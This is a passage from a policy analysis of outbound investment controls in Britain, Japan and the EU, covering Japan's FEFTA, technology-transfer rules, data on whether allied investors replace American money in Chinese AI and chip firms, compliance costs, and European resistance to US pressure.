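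The semiconductor change could still have a small effect on outward deals. Ministers are more likely to call in a foreign joint venture when its technology is linked to one of the listed sectors. Once the new definition takes effect, that link will be clearer for a British company that takes advanced chip-packaging know-how abroad. The company will have no new duty to report the transfer, and ministers will gain no new power over British investment.

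In a separate statement to the UK Parliament, the government said it would also stop requiring notice of certain internal reorganisations. The main changes had still not taken effect after the summer of 2026, when the law firm BCLP's *UK investment screening* (2026) described major amendments as forthcoming. It also reported that a new prime minister had moved the unit that reviews deals out of the Cabinet Office.

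### Japan since Hiroshima

Japan's reservations about outbound controls at the Hiroshima summit are poorly documented, and no Japanese government paper setting them out appears to be public. The summit statement allows for national circumstances, which would have suited a reluctant host, but all seven governments agreed to this allowance and the text does not show who asked for it.

The Hiroshima statement of 20 May 2023 is still the clearest position on outbound controls that Japan's government has publicly supported. Since then, the government does not appear to have either promised or refused to legislate. Britain announced a study and set a period for it, but Japan has made no comparable public commitment against which to measure progress.

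Japanese law is one reason for caution about outbound controls. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA) governs both investment and export controls. Its first article starts from the "freedom of foreign transactions" and allows only the "minimum necessary" control. The Ministry of Finance's *Foreign Investment Screening System Annual Report* (2026) explains that the original 1949 law prohibited foreign transactions in principle. Japan dismantled those restrictions over several decades, partly because of obligations it took on when it joined the OECD in 1964. A broad outbound control would therefore reverse part of that liberalization, though the law allows exceptions on security grounds.

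### What FEFTA already covers

FEFTA requires prior notice of Japanese direct investment abroad only in fishing, leather goods, weapons, equipment for making weapons, and narcotics. The finance minister can recommend that an investor change or abandon such a deal, and can order the change or cancellation if the investor refuses. The grounds include harm to international peace and security. The list does not include semiconductors, AI or quantum technology, so a Japanese company could buy a fifth of a Chinese AI developer without giving prior notice under these rules, unless the developer also worked in a listed industry.

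Japan controls inbound investment much more tightly than outbound investment. The Ministry of Finance generally requires foreign investors to give notice before they buy 1 percent of a listed Japanese company in a designated sector, unless they qualify for an exemption. For most outbound investment, the government relies on reports after the fact. The ministry uses data collected under FEFTA to compile balance-of-payments statistics and follow market trends, but such statistics are unlikely to show which investments transfer sensitive know-how.

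Japan can restrict outward investment much more broadly through sanctions. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it used FEFTA to require permission for new direct investment in Russia. Britain banned new investment there under its own sanctions law that July. Applying Japan's existing powers to Chinese technology companies would require a very different political decision.

Japan relies more on controlling technology than on controlling capital. Under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA), a company needs a licence to give controlled technology to a foreign recipient, whether by selling blueprints, training engineers or contributing to a joint venture. In December 2024 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry added a requirement that companies report planned transfers of selected technologies in which Japanese industry is strong. The first list included carbon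 fibre, multilayer ceramic capacitors (which regulate current in electronic devices) and photoresists (the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits on chips).

A company that plans to transfer one of these technologies abroad, for example to begin production there, must first report the plan. Officials then discuss the risk of leakage with the company and how to reduce it. If they remain concerned, they can require the company to apply for an export licence, which they may refuse. A Japanese manufacturer that wanted to make advanced capacitors with a Chinese partner could therefore face a review before the know-how left Japan, but a venture fund that supplied the same partner with only money and business contacts would not face one.

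Japan's emphasis on controlling technology transfer suits its wider strategy of "strategic indispensability", which means holding a position in critical technologies that other countries cannot easily do without. *Comparing Economic Security Strategies* (Fabry, Köhler-Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the EU learn from this idea. The main threat to the strategy is that Japanese manufacturers lose their lead, and controls on technology transfer address that threat more directly than a ban on buying shares. But they do little to stop Japanese capital from helping Chinese companies develop their own technology.

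### The 2026 amendments in Japan

Japan's parliament amended FEFTA on 29 May 2026, and the government promulgated the changes on 5 June. The Ministry of Finance says the amendment is meant to improve the screening of foreign investment into Japan by matching the treatment of investors more closely to the risk they pose. In June the government also created the Japan Foreign Investment Committee, which brings ministries together to review inbound deals. The ministry does not describe either measure as a response to outbound investment, and the short list of outbound investments that need prior notice appears to be unchanged.

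Under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, Japan's government supports supplies of critical goods, screens equipment that infrastructure operators plan to install, and funds research into important technologies. It can also keep sensitive patent applications secret and restrict their filing abroad, which limits one form of technology leakage. None of these powers lets it stop a Japanese investor from buying into a foreign company. The government's plans for amending the Act in 2026 included financial support for overseas projects that matter to Japan's economic security, which would encourage some outward investment.

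## Whether allies should adopt their own controls

If a fund pays €30 million for 20 percent of a Shanghai company that trains AI models and gets a seat on its board, the fund's legal duties depend mostly on where it is based.

| Fund's home | Must it give notice? | Who could stop the deal? | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Yes, within 30 days after closing, if the company's models fall in the notifiable category | Nobody reviews it in advance, but the rules ban it if the models fall in the prohibited category | US outbound program |
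| Paris | No | Apparently nobody, unless the fund also hands over controlled technology | None that covers the purchase itself |
| London | No | Ministers, if the company does business with Britain | NSI Act |
| Tokyo | Not in advance | The finance minister, but only if the company also works in a listed industry such as weapons | FEFTA |

In New York, whether the deal is banned depends on the AI models involved. Under the present rule, a deal involving a model built for military intelligence would be banned, while one involving a small customer-service model might not be covered. Treasury's October 2026 proposal would ban both.

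Under UK law, a 20 percent stake is below the usual threshold for control, but the board seat could give the fund enough influence over the company to count as control. Ministers would still need the company to have a British connection, such as paying users in Manchester. If the models met the Recommendation's narrow definition of AI, French officials could ask the Paris fund about the deal as part of the Commission's review, but only French law could oblige the fund to answer.

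If a technology company, rather than the fund, formed a joint venture with the same Shanghai developer and contributed its own methods for training models, the American outbound program would still apply because it covers joint ventures too. The company might also need an export licence. The British position would be quite different. Ministers could examine the venture even if the developer had no British customers, because it would gain rights over technology that the British company uses at home. French and Japanese export control officials could stop the transfer if the know-how required a licence. Britain, France and Japan can therefore often stop a company from taking know-how abroad, but they have little power over a fund that brings only money and advice.

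### Whether existing controls leave a gap

European business associations say no new tool is needed. BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations, and the German industry federation BDI argue that export controls and inbound screening already cover the risk, according to EPC's *Sharpening Europe’s economic security tools*. BDI rejected outbound screening outright, while BusinessEurope complained of too little debate about whether Europe needed it.

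Their point about inbound screening is weak because such screening does not apply to investment abroad, but their point about export controls is better. EPC cites Commission figures for 2022 that show 138,764 authorizations and notifications for dual-use trade, worth €57.3 billion, and 813 refusals, worth less than €1 billion. A joint venture that needed advanced chip designs from Europe could already require a licence. Supporters of another law should be able to name something dangerous that a European company could give its Chinese partner and that existing controls do not cover.

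EPC, a Brussels think tank, replies that investors can share skills and techniques without exporting anything, though it leaves open whether this is a problem in practice. MERICS (2025), a report by a German think tank that studies China, offers some support, warning that European companies that rely on Chinese research and development can put their technology at risk over time, and often their market share after that. But this danger is largely commercial, and a security law would be an odd way to protect companies such as carmakers from competitors.

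The gap is easier to see with funds. *Funding A Rival*, a study of Western investment in Chinese technology by the French think tank Ifri, gives the example of High Tech Private Equity, a small German fund that joined a 2022 funding round for the Chinese chip company SJ Semi. The United States has put SJ Semi on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for allegedly helping to modernize the Chinese military. The German fund's investment was legal, and if the fund supplied only money, export controls did not apply.

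How much this matters depends on what investors contribute besides money. Intel and Qualcomm got board seats at some of the Chinese companies they backed, and Ifri notes that some analysts see such seats as a source of contacts and reputation. But nobody seems to have measured well how much these benefits speed up a company's research. The business associations are mostly right about companies that own sensitive technology, and wrong about funds. If allies do legislate, this favours a narrow rule covering only investors who bring expertise or influence over one covering every investment abroad.

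### Whether allied investors replace American ones

The American case for allied controls assumes that allied investors will replace the money that Americans withdraw. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, explained the incentive in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Why the G7 has significance as a collective economic defense mechanism*, written around the time of the Hiroshima summit. When companies leave the Chinese market for political reasons, others can enter it with less competition. The more G7 countries hold back, the more any one of them gains by doing business there. Suzuki was writing about business in general, but if the same holds for investment, voluntary restraint among allies will not last.

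The figures show little sign of it so far. Ifri used Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, to count investments in Chinese AI, semiconductor, quantum and biotechnology companies from 2003 to 2023. Chinese investors made more than three-quarters of the investments in each field. Americans made 1,602 investments across the four fields, about 7 percent of the total.

EU investors took part in only 93 funding rounds between 2019 and 2023, and invested alongside others in 76 of them. They made 64 investments in AI companies, 25 in biotechnology and 11 in semiconductors. In quantum technology, Ifri found one European investment in two decades, and only after checking a second database. An earlier report, MERICS (2023), also found little European involvement in AI. Europe-based investors took part in 3.7 percent of investments in Chinese AI companies between 2017 and 2022.

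European and American investments both fell, whereas European ones should have risen if Europeans had been replacing Americans. American investment peaked in 2021, and in 2023 Americans took part in only 76 rounds. German investors, the most active in the EU, made 14 investments in 2021 and five in 2023. Ifri attributes the American decline mainly to Chinese politics and the Chinese economy, and partly to the proposed US restrictions. These causes would have discouraged Europeans too, so the figures cannot show how Europeans would react to an American ban alone.

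The data have other limits. Ifri assigned investors to countries by headquarters, so it counted Sequoia Capital China as Chinese, although Americans made up about half of the fund's investors. It counted SoftBank's Vision Fund, which backed the facial recognition company SenseTime, as British, although SoftBank is Japanese. Comparable totals for British and Japanese investors are hard to find, which is a serious gap because London and Tokyo are among the first places one would look for backfill. More than half of the semiconductor funding rounds since 2019 had no published value, and a count of deals doesn't measure the know-how that came with them.

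These figures all predate the US outbound program. By the program's first quarter, American investors supplied less than 2 percent of Chinese start-up funding, down from more than 20 percent in 2017 and 2018, according to China Innovation Watch, which uses figures from the data company Dealroom. Total funding that quarter was $6.9 billion, 45 percent less than a year before, so other investors were not making up the loss at that point.

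Much of the replacement money has come from the Chinese state. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which draws on interviews with Chinese investors and start-up employees, reports that foreigners took part in deals worth 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital in 2018 but only about 20 percent in 2023. These shares are much higher than Ifri's because they measure the value of deals instead of the number, and count a deal's full value even if a foreigner supplied a small part of it. They include investors from every foreign country, so any increase in European or Japanese investment was too small to stop the decline. In 2024, state-owned investors supplied 82 percent of new commitments to Chinese venture funds. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and within a year it added a venture capital fund of 100 billion yuan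 ($14 billion).

Chinese AI companies have since raised a great deal of money. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, reports that DeepSeek alone raised $7.4 billion. Wang concludes that a lack of funding is not holding these companies back, and that the US outbound rule may slow them slightly but will probably not change the outcome. She recommends that governments instead limit Chinese companies' access to foreign customers.

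Her argument is persuasive about money, but less so about the other help foreign investors provide. By her own account, early foreign investors were also willing to take large risks in stages, whereas Chinese funds often want quick results. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, and local officials favour projects that will show progress before their next promotion. A patient foreign fund with good contacts could therefore still matter to a particular company. Allied controls might deny China some of this help, but they would do little to reduce the total money available.

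### What controls would cost

No allied government appears to have published an estimate of what outbound controls would cost, but the American experience gives some idea. After six months of the US program, Sidley's *U.S. Outbound Investment Regulations* (2025) reported that American investors had lost interest even in deals that only required notice, and that unclear wording had widened the effect. This is a law firm's impression of the market, but it is consistent with the small number of notifications that Treasury has received. Allies should weigh the risk that a duty to notify would deter investment even though it bans nothing.

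Jason Chipman, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that the October 2026 proposal "will require more substantial compliance programs to manage risk". Some European and Japanese funds already have to follow the American rules, because they employ Americans or have promised their American investors to avoid restricted deals. Allied rules with the same definitions would add little to their costs. But if the EU turned the Recommendation's definition of AI into law, funds would have to apply that definition under EU rules and a much broader one under American rules.

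The burden on authorities could be small. Ifri counted 93 funding rounds over five years, or fewer than 20 a year across the EU. New factories and most joint ventures would add to that number, but a rule requiring investors to report only deals with sensitive start-ups in China would not need a large office.

Lost returns are harder to judge. A fund kept out of the Chinese AI market could miss an early stake in the next DeepSeek, but it would also avoid many losses. Wang reports that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in two years.

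German industry has more to lose from controls than most funds do. According to Ifri, large industrial groups such as Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen made 40 percent of German investments in the four fields, and nearly a third of all German investments went to companies connected with the car industry, especially in autonomous driving. These groups invest partly to keep up with Chinese competitors. A rule modelled on the American proposal, which covers autonomous vehicles, would deprive them of know-how as well as profit. This is probably the best economic argument against broad controls in Europe.

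China could also retaliate. No ally has adopted general outbound controls, so the only precedent is China's response to the United States. In April 2026, China planned to require its leading AI companies to get government approval before taking American money, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. By June, it had told the start-ups Moonshot and StepFun to refuse such money unless they had clearance, The Next Web reported in *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*. China also tightened its controls on outbound investment. These measures were part of a wider dispute over technology, so they cannot all count as retaliation for the US program.

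These restrictions are also strange as a punishment, because they keep out much the same American money that Washington wants to keep at home. Because the instructions to Moonshot and StepFun concerned American capital, they may make European and Japanese investors more attractive to Chinese companies. That would increase both the chance of backfill, in which allied investors replace American ones, and the cost to allies of giving up the business.

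An ally would have more to fear from restrictions on trade. China has already limited exports of rare earth minerals in its dispute with the United States, and European industry depends heavily on Chinese supplies. Suzuki argues that the G7 should prepare joint responses to such pressure and explain them to industry beforehand. If allies act at all, this risk is a good reason to act together, since China could more easily single out a country that acted alone.

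### Whether to name China

The US program names the countries it covers, while the EU's review and the British NSI Act are country-neutral. Naming China makes a rule easier to follow, because a Paris fund investing in Boston would know at once that it had nothing to report. A country-neutral duty to notify would produce a lot of paperwork about harmless deals in friendly countries.

Companies can change their legal home, as Manus did, and Rhodium Group notes that many Chinese biotechnology companies are registered in the Cayman Islands. A country-neutral law would cover such companies without elaborate tests of who controls them. It might also be easier to defend diplomatically, although China would still recognize its purpose.

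Governments could instead name particular companies, as the Pentagon does in its list of Chinese military companies. Such lists give investors certainty but often come too late. Ifri found that at least twelve Chinese AI and semiconductor companies on US sanctions lists had received American money, in most cases before they were listed. The Paris investment firm Cathay Capital and the car parts maker Valeo took part in three funding rounds alongside the Chinese fund IDG Capital, the last on 3 January 2024, weeks before the Pentagon listed IDG.

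A sensible compromise would be a law that could apply to any country but required investors to notify the government only about investments in countries it had designated as risky. The government would still have to name China at some point, but it could add or remove countries without a new law. The Commission came close to this approach when it let member states set priorities by country.

### Resistance to American direction

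In late November 2026, European governments objected loudly to an American attempt to direct their policy towards China. The dispute concerned export controls on chipmaking equipment and did not directly involve outbound investment. It was over the MATCH Act, a bill that American senators from both parties introduced in April and that would press allies to align their export controls with American ones. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing chips, is the company with the most to lose. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, reports that the Dutch government thinks the bill goes too far.

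EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He also said that European export controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", a remark that Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026) also reports. Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026).

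Šefčovič had asked member states to review outbound investment, so the "no leakage" remark should not be read as a verdict on it. His demand for agreement between allies applies more widely. European governments that reject American export rules for ASML are unlikely to accept an American list of forbidden investments for their own funds.

They have less reason to complain about the present outbound program, which mostly binds Americans, than about the MATCH Act, which is aimed at European companies. The proposed duty on American executives to report deals by their European employers would make the two disputes more alike. Šefčovič still offered, according to Xinhua, to "deepen coordination with the U.S. through dialogue and on an equal footing". American pressure may therefore have more effect on how and when an allied rule comes about than on whether Europe would ever accept one.

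Allies have a precedent for agreeing on controls. Suzuki describes how the United States persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate informally on controlling exports of chipmaking equipment. Those controls had an advantage that investment controls lack, because only a few companies in a few countries make the most advanced machines, while money is available from many more places, including the Chinese state. Allies that adopted outbound controls would have to accept economic and diplomatic harm with much less assurance that China would go without the investment.
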